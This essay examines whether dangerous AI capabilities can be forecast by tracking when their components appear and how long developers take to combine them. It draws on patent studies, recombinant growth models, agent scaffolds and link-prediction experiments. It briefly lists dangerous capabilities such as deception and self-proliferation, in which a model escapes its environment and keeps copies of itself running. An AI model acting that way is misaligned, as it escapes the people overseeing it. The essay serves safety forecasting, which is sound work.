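# Forecasting dangerous AI capabilities from the combination of existing components

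## The proposal to forecast AI capabilities from their parts

In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which combined two of its earlier products. Operator could scroll, click and type on websites but could not analyse a subject in depth. Deep research could work through a question in many steps and write a report, but could not operate a website or read pages behind a login. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) describes the new system as having the abilities of both.

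The case suggests a way to forecast what AI systems will be able to do. A forecaster would list the components an ability needs, note when each becomes available, and estimate how long developers will take to combine them. A component is any ability or technique that someone can demonstrate and date on its own. If the method works for dangerous abilities, governments and companies could prepare for a system before anyone has built it.

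ChatGPT agent also shows why people want such a method. OpenAI handled the system under the "High" biological and chemical category of its safety rules, which covers models that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The company did this as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the system could provide such help. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, the agent scored 68.9 percent, 17.4 points above deep research. It is hard to say how much of that gain came from combining two products, because OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) also lists a new underlying model, a terminal for running code and connections to outside applications.

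### Agents, scaffolds and dangerous capabilities

An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by acting on software or the world and reading the results. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) points out that researchers have not settled on a definition, but this one fits the systems discussed here. Most of them are built around a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text and by itself can only produce more text. Developers turn the model into an agent by adding a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools and a memory, carries out the actions it writes, and feeds back the results until the task ends. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, credit advances in combining models with tools for the increasingly powerful agents that appeared after January 2025.

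A scaffold can greatly change what a model achieves. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, describe a test in which OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5 percent of a set of buffer overflows, a common kind of software flaw. Another team then put the same model into a new scaffold, Project Naptime, and it exploited 71 percent of the flaws on the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly.

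That test was a capability evaluation, in which evaluators set a system tasks and score its performance under stated conditions. Success proves that the system has the ability, but failure is much weaker evidence that it doesn't, because the system might have succeeded with a better scaffold or prompt.

A dangerous capability is an ability that could contribute to severe harm, such as running a cyberattack from start to finish without help. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) listed nine, including cyber-offence, deception, weapons acquisition, long-horizon planning and self-proliferation. A model capable of self-proliferation can break out of its computer environment and keep copies of itself running elsewhere. They were concerned with harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. They expected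 the riskiest scenarios to combine several capabilities and called for research into which combinations would be worst.

Two of their remarks complicate the idea of a watch list. They left out generally useful abilities such as browsing the internet, although they granted that these might matter too. Anyone who tracks components has to include them, because a browser or a terminal may be the part that an attack still lacks. They also noted that a user, a hired worker or another AI system can sometimes supply a missing capability, so an AI system that lacks one may still be dangerous.

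### Where the idea comes from

Economists and students of technology have long described invention as the recombination of things that already exist. Schumpeter (1934), in *The Theory of Economic Development*, defined enterprise as carrying out new combinations, and Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, modeled economic growth with new ideas formed by reconfiguring old ones. The economist W. Brian Arthur made combination the central mechanism of technological change. *Where Darwin doesn't fit* (Arthur, 2009) gives the example of GPS, which combines satellites, computer chips, radio receivers, transmitters and atomic clocks. Arthur and Wolfgang Polak also simulated the process. Their program wired simple logic circuits together at random and kept any circuit that met a need on a list, so that it could become a part of later circuits. After about a quarter of a million steps, the program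 had produced an 8-bit adder, the basis of a simple calculator. When they removed the simpler needs from the list, the complex circuits never appeared. Some people already use the idea of recombination to look ahead. *Combinational inventions*, from the European Patent Office (EPO), describes how changes in the pairing of patent classes can reveal a trend while filings are still few.

This explains rather well where a technology came from, but it is much less help in predicting what comes next. Arthur himself said that future technologies will derive from present ones, "though we cannot say exactly how".

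Miles Brundage, then at Arizona State University, raised the same difficulty for AI in *Modeling Progress in AI* (2015). He gave the example of a customer service worker whose job needs both language and perception. Even if one system handles language impressively and another perceives impressively, people may not be able to combine the two abilities in one system and automate the job. A forecast therefore has to model how easily abilities can be integrated, as well as progress on each one.

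Brundage borrowed an idea from psychology, where researchers had explained general intelligence by positive interactions between mental abilities. In AI, a positive interaction would mean that two abilities strengthen each other when one system has both, and a negative interaction would mean that both work less well together than alone. A forecaster could then extrapolate each ability separately and use the interactions to judge how hard it would be to combine them. He sketched this approach and left the measurements to later work.

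Both kinds of interaction appeared in an experiment seven years later. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) tested one language model on answering questions by reasoning in words, by searching Wikipedia, or by alternating between the two. On a fact-checking test, alternating scored 60.9 percent, against 56.3 for reasoning alone and 58.9 for searching alone. On questions that required facts from several articles, it scored 27.4, above searching alone (25.7) but below reasoning alone (29.4).

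The researchers then read a sample of the failures on the second test. Invented facts accounted for 56 percent of failures when the model only reasoned, and for none when it could also search. But reasoning errors rose from 16 to 47 percent of failures, partly because the model got stuck repeating its earlier steps. The two methods failed about equally often, so reasoning errors increased in number as well as in share. A forecaster could not have predicted from either component's score whether the reduction in invented facts would outweigh the increase in reasoning errors.

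AI companies' safety plans already include a method similar to the component method but simpler. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) reconstructs it from the plans of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A company works out how future models could cause harm, picks "precursor capabilities" that should appear before the dangerous ones, and tests for them. If a model shows a precursor, the company stops development or deployment until it has adequate precautions.

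The scheme works only if the gap between a precursor capability and the dangerous one is long enough to run a test in. Barnett and Thiergart, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, found no way to predict the gap's size, or even to be sure that there is one. They added that evaluators had no track record of accurate forecasts. The component method tries to estimate the gap from how long earlier combinations took.

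### The argument in six steps

Written out, the case for forecasting from components has five premises and a conclusion.

1. Forecasters can describe the dangerous capability in advance as a combination of components that they can name.
2. They can pick out the combinations that developers will make from those that nobody will make.
3. The wait for integration, counted from the arrival of the last necessary component, follows a distribution narrow enough to use.
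4. That distribution holds for AI.
5. The strength of the components tells forecasters how well the whole will work.
6. So tracking components gives warning in time to act.

The first premise looks strongest for hacking, which Shevlane and colleagues could break into finding a flaw, writing code to exploit it, making decisions inside the network and avoiding detection. It is weaker where an AI system might achieve the same goal in a way that no human expert has thought of. If forecasters leave a necessary component off the list, they raise the alarm too early, but if they include an unnecessary one, they keep waiting for it while someone builds the dangerous system without it. The section "What counts as a component and when components count as integrated" covers how to draw up such a list and date its entries.

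A forecaster with a good list of components must still predict which combinations developers will try. A catalogue of 100 components allows 4,950 pairs and 161,700 sets of three, and developers will try only a few. User demand is one clue. OpenAI had noticed that many of the requests people gave to Operator suited deep research better, which gave it a reason to combine the two, but a forecaster outside the company would not have seen those requests. "Which of the many possible combinations get made" tests whether forecasting methods can predict developers' choices from public data.

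The third premise is that waiting times vary little enough to plan around. A safety agency could plan if most combinations arrived between one and three years after their last component, but if the range ran from a month to twenty years, knowing the average would hardly help. "How long new combinations took in the patent record" examines this spread using patents, which offer many dated combinations from many fields.

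The fourth premise is separate because AI may not follow the pattern that patents show. Engineers who combine two machines usually have to design the connection. In a language model, one larger training run can improve coding, planning and the use of tools together, and the combined ability may appear at the same time. Barnett and Thiergart describe this possibility as a failure with no warning period, in which a common cause produces the precursor and the dangerous capability at the same time. There would then be no wait between the two to measure. "Tool use and planning in language models, 2021 to 2026" examines the best-documented case, and "Other combinations in the history of AI, set against patents" examines whether it was typical.

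Premise five can fail in either direction. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that a strong score on a reasoning test does not establish that a system can plan or use tools reliably. But several moderate abilities may be enough for effective action in a suitable workflow. Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) are mainly concerned with this second possibility in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*. They argue that researchers who study models in isolation underestimate what agents can do once they interact with tools, people and one another. Their position paper gives reasons to expect such underestimates but does not measure how common they are. The section "Whether scores on components predict performance of the whole" covers the relevant experiments.

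The five premises do not quite establish the conclusion, because the delay between the last component's arrival and integration could be predictable but too short. The warning is useful only if this delay, *L*, is longer than the total time people need to notice the component and prepare. They also have to be able to see the component, and Bengio and colleagues report that outsiders know little about the systems AI companies use only internally.

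"Hacking, self-replication and biology: what component tests showed in advance" tests the whole argument on the abilities that matter most. "Extrapolating whole-task scores instead of tracking components" considers a rival to premise five, in which evaluators measure the complete task from the start and project the trend. "How much warning component tracking could give" tests the conclusion directly, and "What the evidence supports" weighs all six steps together. Some steps could hold even if others fail. If the waits turn out to vary too much to forecast dates, for example, evaluators could still use a list of missing components to decide what to test for next.

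## What counts as a component and when components count as integrated

A forecast from components depends on when the last necessary component became available and when someone made the components work together. There are several ways to date each event, and the choice can change the measured time between them by decades.

### Dating the parts and the whole

A component, such as the ability to call a search engine or break a goal into steps, becomes available when a system first passes a test for it. The wait for integration starts when the last necessary component, called the limiting component, becomes available.

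The wait can end at either a joint demonstration or reliable integration. A joint demonstration is the first public system in which the components work together at all. Reliable integration comes later, when a system reaches a score fixed in advance on tasks that need all the components. The model in the ReAct experiment combined reasoning with searching, but on one of the two tests it would have failed any pass mark that required the combination to outscore each part alone.

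If the components become available at times *t*₁ to *t*ₙ, the limiting date *T* is the latest of these. If they are demonstrated together at *J* and integrated reliably at *R*, the integration lag can be defined as either *J* − *T* or *R* − *T*, and a reported lag means little unless the definition is given. A negative lag points to a mistake in the component list, because the components were combined before the supposed last one was available. Either that component was unnecessary or its test was harder than the whole task requires.

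Nanotechnology shows how much the starting date matters. The US Patent and Trademark Office created a class for it in October 2004 and then added older patents to it. *Long-run dynamics of the U.S. patent classification system* (Lafond and Kim, 2017) reports that researchers have dated the first nanotechnology patent to 1975, 1978 and 1986. If an inventor combined nanotechnology with an older technology in 2006, the lag would be 31, 28 or 20 years counted from those patents, but two years counted from the creation of the class.

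### Components that are hard to isolate

Many components are themselves combinations. *Invention as a Combinatorial Process* (Youn, Bettencourt and colleagues, 2014) points out that a laser needs highly reflective optical cavities, a sufficiently pure material to intensify light and a supply of light at specific wavelengths. An engineer who builds a laser into a printer still treats the laser as one part. Similarly, *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) notes that research into software vulnerabilities could count as one capability or as several, one for each type of flaw.

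Listing a component's parts instead of the component itself usually lengthens the measured lag. A laser cannot arrive before its parts do, so a forecaster who lists the parts will usually start counting from an earlier date. Either list can work, as long as the forecaster uses the same level of detail for past cases and for the forecast.

Some components exist only in a weak form at first. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, looked for planning in five Qwen-3 language models of different sizes. They gave the models openings such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural continuation is "an accountant", and a model can reliably produce "an" rather than "a" only if it has already selected the noun. The largest model, with 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), produced "an" in more than 80 percent of the cases that called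 for it, while the two smallest always produced "a".

The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters fell in between. They often chose the wrong article, yet they contained internal features that represented the coming noun. When the researchers amplified those features fivefold in the cases where the models had failed, the models became much more likely to choose "an". So whether an 8-billion-parameter model has this component depends on how strong the ability must be to count. Counting the component as present from its first trace would be a mistake, because an ability too weak to change the output adds little to a larger system. The trace is still a useful hint that a somewhat bigger model will have the full ability.

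Planning is also difficult to treat as a component because a language model has no separate planning module whose first appearance could be dated. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, observed that researchers had not examined what having a capability means for such systems. This is a practical problem because two models can produce the same result in different ways. Anthropic researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyme. They found a representation of "rabbit" in the model before it started the next line, and when they suppressed that representation, the line ended in "habit" instead.

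In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the same line to Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller model. It also produced a rhyme, but its representation of the rhyming word affected the output only at the very end of the line. The researchers call this improvisation. On programming tasks, Gemma switched between planning and improvisation, sometimes from one prediction to the next. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) similarly reports that interventions at the line break did not change the rhyme in other small open models. Those models are 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the one in the original experiment. They may be too small to plan, or may plan in a way the researchers' tools cannot detect.

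A good rhyme therefore doesn't prove planning. A forecaster who cannot look inside the model needs a task that the model can't do by improvising, such as choosing the article before a noun when the right one is the less common "an". The forecaster also has to define "planning". In these experiments it means settling on a later word in advance, while people who build agents usually mean breaking a goal into steps, which is a different component that models acquire at a different time.

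### Scaffolds, training and groups of agents

Developers can join components outside the model or inside it. *Beyond Pipelines* (Sang, Xiao et al., 2025) defines the two arrangements in terms of a policy, a rule for choosing actions. In a pipeline-based agent, outside code or a prompt controls how the model's policy turns into an action. In a model-native agent, the agent's policy is the model's own, because training has taught the model when to plan and when to use a tool.

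ReAct belongs to the pipeline type. OpenAI's o3 and Moonshot's K2 learned to use tools during training. Research agents have gone through both stages. Google's early Deep Research followed an engineered sequence of searches, while OpenAI trained a model to direct the whole process.

Components count as integrated here whether a scaffold connects them or training combines them in one model, because the harm a system can do depends on its actions. A forecaster should still record which method a system uses. Someone can write a scaffold around an existing model without retraining it, which makes an early demonstration of the combined components more likely. But Sang and colleagues describe such systems as brittle when conditions differ from those scripted, so reliable integration may have to wait for training. Training can also produce the last component and the combination in a single run,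 with no lag between them.

The components may be spread across several agents. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, may first appear in a network of agents that have complementary skills but individually lack general intelligence. They call this the patchwork hypothesis.

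One example is a group of agents that produces a financial report. One agent coordinates the work and writes the final summary, another searches for news and company filings, a third extracts the figures, and a fourth runs code to analyse trends. Together they can do a financial analysis that none of them could do alone. Standard protocols already let agents find and use one another's skills, so nobody has to design such a group as a whole. A better coordinating agent could suddenly increase what the group can do.

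This makes the date of integration hard to observe. Tomašev and colleagues warn that a patchwork may not arrive at a clear moment, and suggest watching for groups that routinely solve tasks no member can solve alone. A forecaster can apply the same test to a single dangerous capability by treating the group as one system and dating the joint demonstration from the first task it completes that needs all the components. The forecaster then has to state what counts as part of the system and how much people may help. Tomašev and colleagues would still count a group that hires human experts for narrow jobs, if the agents set the objectives and coordinate the work.

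### Two meanings of "emergent"

Writers often call an ability of this kind emergent, meaning that the whole has a property that none of its parts has. Miehling and colleagues use the word this way for systems of simple agents whose joint abilities exceed those of any member. In research on language models, the word more often refers to a sudden rise on a scaling curve, which plots performance against the size of the model or its training data. An ability is emergent in this sense if small models lack it, large models have it, and nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the small ones.

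*Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) recounts a well-known example in which a model with 6 billion parameters scored 1 percent on three-digit addition, one with 13 billion scored 8 percent, and one with 175 billion scored 80 percent. Researchers disagree about how abrupt such rises are. Some look gradual under a more continuous measure of success, although other studies cast doubt on how widely that holds.

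Krakauer and colleagues would reserve the word for cases where a new, simpler description of the whole predicts its behaviour without following every part, as fluid dynamics predicts a flow without tracking molecules. This is stricter than either usage, though it does not require a jump.

Forecasting from components requires only that a whole can do things its parts cannot. Even a scaffold that an engineer designed line by line qualifies. The approach does not depend on sudden jumps in capability, which would make it harder to use. If a component goes from useless to reliable between one model and the next, a forecaster has no weak version to notice first. The whole can also improve sharply while its parts improve smoothly, for example when a task consists of a long chain of steps.

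### Components named in hindsight

People often recognise a component only after seeing what it led to. A history written with today's list of components therefore makes past combinations look easier to foresee than they were, which is a serious problem for the first premise.

When the US patent office introduces a new technology code, it also applies the code to earlier patents that contain the technology. Youn and colleagues counted combinations using the resulting set of codes, which is consistent back to 1790. A forecaster working when those earlier patents were granted could not have consulted it.

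Lafond and Kim found that 40 percent of the patents granted in 1976 were in a different main class by 2015. The patent office's historical records show that it kept adding about two and a half classes a year, although most technology classes would seem to date from the nineteenth century, with few added since, if judged by the current classes. The class for artificial intelligence dates from 1998, but its oldest patent is from 1963, for an "adaptive neuron" that the office originally filed under electrical communications.

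Hindsight also seems to affect the classification of important inventions most. Reclassified patents received 24 citations on average, compared with 10 for the rest. Much of that gap could reflect age, since older patents have had more time to collect citations and to be reclassified. But when Lafond and Kim compared patents from the same year and original class, a difference remained among older patents.

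Some evidence suggests that a new field can be detected before it has a name. In *Prediction of Emerging Technologies*, Érdi, Makovi and colleagues (2012) tried to detect a class for fabrics that the patent office created in 1997. They described each patent by how much patents in each of 36 fields had cited it, leaving out citations from its own field, and grouped patents with similar citation patterns. Using only data up to the start of 1991, they found a group that closely matched the later class, with a correlation of 0.91.

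The test was favourable, though. Érdi and colleagues chose this part of the patent system partly because they knew it contained a new class, and they acknowledge that their method cannot determine the right number of groups in advance. Fabrics were probably also an easy case. Lafond and Kim found that 2,615 of the 2,654 patents granted from 1976 onwards that moved into the class when it was created came from a single older class. The patents in the artificial intelligence class came mostly from two classes that the patent office has since abolished, which suggests that the boundaries in computing were much less settled.

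### Fixing the list in advance

Safety researchers have begun to list the components of a dangerous capability before the capability exists. Pistillo and Stix (2024), in *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, propose breaking the capability into "precursory capabilities", smaller abilities with causal links to one another and to the final capability. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) calls for national or international standards bodies to agree on a common list.

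*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* recommends starting from a particular attacker and looking for the abilities that would make a critical difference. General programming skill is not one of them if the attacker is a software developer inside the company, who already has it, but it would have to be included for an AI system working alone.

Hindsight can do less damage if forecasters commit themselves early. A workable rule has five parts:

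1. Describe the whole task, its pass mark and the conditions, including the tools, the number of attempts and the human help allowed.
2. List the necessary components at one level of detail, and give each its own test and pass mark.
3. Publish the list with a date before any system has passed the whole task.
4. Keep the original list after any revision, and score the forecast against both.
5. If a system passes the whole task but fails the test for a component, record the list as wrong.

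A question on the forecasting site Metaculus is a test case for much of this rule. In *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, Anthony (2020) asked in January 2020 when a single system would meet four requirements. It had to pass a version of the Turing test, in which a machine imitates a human in conversation, and solve Winograd schemas, which are sentences with pronouns that take common sense to interpret. It also had to do well on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, and explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play. The system also had to be able to explain its own answers, a condition meant to rule out a bundle of separate programs.

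Six years later, the list still made progress easy to track. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) relayed a count by Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI. He credited GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas, GPT-4 with the SAT and GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, which left only the Atari game. A summary of a social media post is weak evidence that the models met every detail of the conditions. If the count is right, the game was the last missing component and the wait for integration had not yet begun. Metaculus still listed the question as open in 2026, and its forecast had moved from October 2027 to June 2028.

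The early commitment worked as intended, because it kept anyone from quietly dropping the Atari game once it became inconvenient. But the list was still flawed. Companies released capable general-purpose agents in the meantime, and most of what those agents do hardly requires exploring an Atari game. The requirement for a single system also has a gap, since a developer could meet it by training one model on all four tasks without creating anything very general.

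The question also lacked a separate test of the overall capability. It defined weakly general AI as a single system passing all four component tests, so a system that failed one could not qualify, and there was no way to find out whether a component was unnecessary. Forecasters can avoid this problem with a capability such as hacking, where evaluators can check whether a system takes over a test network, regardless of which components they expected it to need.

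## Which of the many possible combinations get made

A list of *n* components allows *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so doubling a list of 100 components raises the number of pairs from 4,950 to 19,900. If a combination can have any number of parts, the total grows much faster. There are then about 2ⁿ combinations, because each component is either included or left out. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, an essay on models of innovation, points out that 266 components allow about 10⁸⁰ combinations, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe.

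Developers will make almost none of these, and the second premise is that forecasters can pick out the few they will.

### Why most combinations go untried

Weitzman compared innovation to the work of an agricultural research station, which crosses existing plant varieties to get better ones. He also used the example of Edison, who combined thousands of materials with the rest of his light bulb before he found a filament that worked. Tsur and Zemel (2006), in *Endogenous Recombinant Growth*, restate Weitzman's model in a form that is easy to follow step by step:

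1. An economy has *A* useful ideas, which allow *A*(*A* − 1)/2 pairs.
2. Some of those pairs already existed in the previous period. The others, *H* in number, are new "seed ideas" that nobody has tried.
3. The economy spends a fraction *s* of its output *Y* on research, so each seed idea receives *sY*/*H*.
4. A seed idea turns into a useful one with probability π(*sY*/*H*). The probability is zero without spending and rises with spending, but with constant or diminishing returns.
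5. The successes, *H* × π(*sY*/*H*) of them, join the stock of useful ideas, and the process starts again with a larger *A*.

If money doesn't limit testing, this process starts slowly and then grows very fast. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* works through an example with 100 ideas in which 1 percent of pairs are useful. Testing all 4,950 pairs yields 49 new ideas. The 149 ideas then form 6,076 untested pairs, which yield another 61. After a few more rounds, each round produces far more ideas than all earlier rounds combined.

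Research costs limit how many of the possible combinations get tested. Suppose it costs $1 million to test a pair. The United States had an economy of about $21 trillion in 2020, so it could test at most 21 million pairs a year, even if it did nothing else. It could afford to test the 1.6 million untested pairs in period 5 of the essay's example, but not the 153 million in period 6.

The number of combinations then stops mattering because each seed idea receives very little money when *H* is huge. For small amounts, the chance of success is nearly proportional to spending, so π(*x*) ≈ π′(0)*x*, where π′(0) is the rate at which the first spending raises the chance of success. The number of successes is therefore about *H* × π′(0) × *sY*/*H*, which simplifies to π′(0)*sY* and doesn't depend on *H*. Doubling the number of seed ideas halves the money for each and roughly halves each one's chance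 of success. Weitzman concluded that the ultimate limit on growth is people's ability "to process an abundance of potentially new ideas into usable form".

If he was right, the fact that nobody has made a combination is only weak evidence that it would not work, because people may not have had time to try it. A forecaster should also expect developers to work through more of the backlog when research capacity grows, for example because AI systems do more of the testing. According to the essay, AI might speed up the search in some fields for a while, but probably no computer could keep up with the number of combinations forever.

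*Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2022) proposed a rival model in which combinations differ in quality and people benefit only from one that beats the current best. The essay illustrates this with productivity drawn from a normal distribution. If the current best is average, about half of new combinations improve on it. If it is one standard deviation above average, finding a better one takes about six attempts on average, and at five standard deviations it takes more than three million. Growth can stay steady because the number of possible combinations also grows very fast. This requires people to sort through the possibilities at no cost and do expensive research only on the promising ones.

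Both models explain how a whole economy grows but not which pairs people will pick, so forecasters have to look at what inventors have actually combined.

### What inventors have combined

Youn and colleagues studied US patents from 1790 to 2010 using the technology codes that patent examiners assign. Of these patents, 77 percent have at least two codes. In the nineteenth century nearly half of all patents had only one, but that share has since fallen to about 12 percent. About 60 percent of patents have a set of codes that no earlier patent had, and this share has hardly changed in almost 200 years.

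The 60 percent figure can make invention seem more adventurous than it usually is, because adding one code to a familiar set of five counts as a new combination, and the codes are narrow. One code, for example, covers devices that use superconductors above 30 kelvin for measuring or testing. In recent years, about half of the patents with several codes have had all of them in a single broad class. Even the patent on recombinant DNA, which most people would call a breakthrough, had 20 of its 24 codes in one class.

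The patent office's 160,000 or so codes allow about 13 billion pairs, not counting larger sets. Inventors have used only a tiny part of the possible combinations, and their choices have been far from random. Youn and colleagues roughly estimate that if inventors had picked combinations at random when there were 10,000 codes, the chance of picking the same one twice would have been around 1 in 10,000. But about 40 percent of patents reuse an existing combination, and a few combinations account for a large share of the use.

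This is encouraging for forecasters, since they could not predict random choices. But Youn and colleagues found no sign that technologies that had been available for longer were used more often, so a technology's age is of little help in forecasting. They suggest several reasons why most combinations never appear: industries get locked into established paths, many products would be useless (an espresso-making toothbrush, for instance), and some technologies may not fit together. They did not test which of these matters most.

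*Combinatorial Innovation and Research Strategies* (Clancy, 2015) uses a model of learning to explain which combinations researchers try. In the model, researchers do not know in advance which elements work well together, so they use evidence from each attempt to choose the next project. Their best strategy is to divide their time between combinations that already look good and unfamiliar ones. A field becomes less productive as researchers use up its good combinations, unless someone discovers a new element or learns something new about how existing elements connect.

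He tested the idea on all 8.3 million utility patents that the United States granted between 1836 and 2012, or about one patent for every 1,500 possible pairs of codes. In his dissertation, *Combinatorial innovation, evidence from patent data, and mandated innovation* (2015), he estimated how likely a pair of technologies was to appear together in a given year. The probability was higher if inventors had combined the pair before and if they combined each technology with many others, and it declined over time. Changes in the connections between technologies also helped forecast how fast patenting in a class would grow one to five years later.

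The probability of a combination was higher when the pair had been combined before and when both parts were widely used. Only the second factor can help a forecaster with a pair that nobody has combined, so predictions of new pairs rely heavily on popularity. The later experiments with AI papers confirm this.

*Combinations of technology in US patents, 1926–2009* (Clancy, 2018) found that US patents have made fewer and fewer novel connections between technologies since the 1950s. Its estimates were consistent with fields being "fished out" unless inventors keep finding new connections. This decline is compatible with the steady 60 percent that Youn and colleagues found, because they counted new sets of technology codes, while Clancy counted new pairs of technologies. If inventors have already paired A with B, B with C, and A with C, the first patent to use all three has a new set of codes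 but no new connections.

*Recombinant uncertainty in technological search* (Fleming, 2001) found that experiments with new components and new combinations lead to less useful inventions on average, but with more varied results. Suppose, as a made-up example, that usefulness is normally distributed, with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 for familiar combinations, and a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 4 for unfamiliar ones. An unfamiliar combination is then about 17 times as likely to score above 16. A forecaster who assumes that developers will stick to reliable combinations would usually be right but could miss the few combinations with the largest effects.

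### Predicting the next pair of AI concepts

Krenn, Buffoni and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting the Future of AI with AI*, tested whether a program can predict which AI ideas researchers will combine next. They collected 143,000 papers on AI and machine learning from 1992 to 2020. They used software to extract recurring phrases from the titles and abstracts, then removed by hand the ones that were not concepts, which left 64,719 concepts. They linked two concepts whenever both appeared in the title or abstract of the same paper. The finished network had about 17.9 million links, less than 1 percent of the 2.1 billion possible pairs.

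The test, Science4Cast, began as a public competition in 2021. Each method received 10 million pairs of concepts that had no link one, three or five years before 2021, and ranked them by how likely they were to be linked by 2021. In a harder-sounding version, the method had to find pairs that would appear together in at least three papers.

Krenn and colleagues scored the rankings by AUC, the chance that a method places a random pair that did combine above a random pair that did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The best methods reached 0.93 for new pairs and more than 0.995 for pairs with at least three papers. The second score was so high that the researchers looked for duplicated data and other errors, but they found none that explained it and left the cause as an open question.

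#### How much of the score comes from popularity

The most successful methods used measurements of the network rather than the text of the papers. These measurements included how many links each concept had, how many neighbours two concepts shared and how these numbers had changed. The competition's baseline, for example, fed 15 such numbers for each pair of concepts into a small neural network. Methods that learned their own features did worse.

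Two of the methods involved no training. One scored each pair of concepts by adding together the number of links each concept already had, so pairs of popular concepts scored high. It never came first, but it beat some of the trained methods. The other counted the neighbours that the two concepts shared, and it came consistently close to the best trained methods. One team that trained a model found that the model's most informative feature was a concept's number of links.

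Popularity explains much of the success, though not all of it. A concept that appears in thousands of abstracts will eventually appear alongside almost any other concept. The ten most connected concepts include "neural network" and "deep learning", but also "real world", "experimental result" and "large scale", which are not components. Links also became more concentrated on a few concepts over time, which makes popularity a better predictor.

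This is a problem for forecasting dangerous capabilities. Most of the 10 million pairs were presumably obscure, and a method can get a high AUC by ranking them at the bottom. A list of agent components would include web browsing, running code, memory and planning, which are all popular. Ranking by popularity would put nearly every pair near the top without distinguishing between them. A more relevant test would compare pairs whose components are about equally popular, and the overall AUC does not measure how well a method would do on that test.

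Popularity is also least informative when a component is new, which is when the component method starts counting. Some concepts in the test had no earlier links. One team gave these the average features of other recently introduced concepts, which raised the AUC of its models by about 0.02. But this treats every new concept as typical, so a technique that is about to change the field would look the same as one that everybody will forget.

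The concept list was also drawn from papers published up to 2020, and this hindsight made the test somewhat easier than real forecasting. The methods predict links only between concepts already on the list. Krenn and colleagues describe creating new concepts as a separate and more difficult problem.

#### Sharing an abstract and working together

A link in this network is much weaker evidence than a demonstration of two concepts working together. Two concepts can share an abstract because a researcher compared them, a survey covered both, or someone proposed combining them. An experiment like ReAct would create the same link whether the combination beat both of its parts or neither. Requiring three papers removes some accidental links, but all three could compare rival techniques that nobody combines.

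The network can also miss real combinations. It includes only published papers, and a company can combine two products without publishing a paper about it. Pairs also poorly describe a system such as ChatGPT agent, which needed a browser, a terminal, a capable model and software to connect them. If each pair of these parts had already appeared in some abstract, the network would show nothing new when OpenAI combined them all.

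Krenn and colleagues were trying to build a tool that suggests research topics, so it was reasonable for them to predict which concepts would appear together in an abstract. They caution that a predicted link does not indicate how important the combination will be. The most predictable links may also be the least surprising, they note, while work that joins distant fields often has more impact. The high AUC is good evidence that AI researchers choose topics in predictable ways, but only indirect evidence about which working systems developers will build.

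### How often an alarm would be right

Even if a shared abstract meant that two concepts had been combined in a working system, a model with an AUC of 0.93 could easily produce more false alarms than correctly predicted links, because new links are rare. Krenn and colleagues report that only about 1 to 3 percent of the unlinked pairs became linked.

Suppose a catalogue of 100 components has 4,950 possible pairs, and developers will combine 2 percent of them, or 99 pairs. A forecaster has a method with an AUC of 0.93 and raises an alarm for every pair that scores above some threshold. To work out how many alarms are right, we need to know how the scores are distributed, which we cannot infer from the AUC alone. A common assumption is that the scores of combined and uncombined pairs follow two normal curves of equal width.

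Under this assumption the AUC equals Φ(*d*/√2), where *d* is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations, and Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard normal distribution below *z*. An AUC of 0.93 gives a *d* of about 2.09. If the forecaster accepts false alarms for 10 percent of the pairs that will not combine, the threshold lies 1.28 standard deviations above the centre of the curve for those pairs. That is 0.81 below the centre of the other curve, so about 79 percent of the pairs that will combine score above the threshold.

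The forecaster would then catch 78 of the 99 real combinations, but would also raise 485 false alarms. Only about 14 percent of the alarms would be right. A stricter threshold improves this at the cost of missing more combinations:

| False-alarm rate | Combinations caught | Combinations missed | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78 | 21 | 485 | 14% |
| 5% | 66 | 33 | 243 | 21% |
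| 1% | 40 | 59 | 49 | 45% |

The share of alarms that are right depends strongly on how rare combinations are. At a 10 percent false-alarm rate, that share would be about 7 percent if 1 percent of pairs combine, and about 20 percent if 3 percent do. One Science4Cast team found that its input measurements were heavily skewed, with most values close to zero, so real scores may not follow the normal curves assumed here. Two methods with the same AUC can also perform very differently at strict thresholds, where a safety agency would probably want to operate.

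The difficulty remains for pairs with three or more papers, despite the near-perfect score, because such pairs must be rarer still. Suppose 1 pair in 1,000 reaches three papers. With an AUC of 0.995 and a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, the method would, by the same calculation, catch about 91 percent of these pairs, but only about 8 percent of its alarms would be correct.

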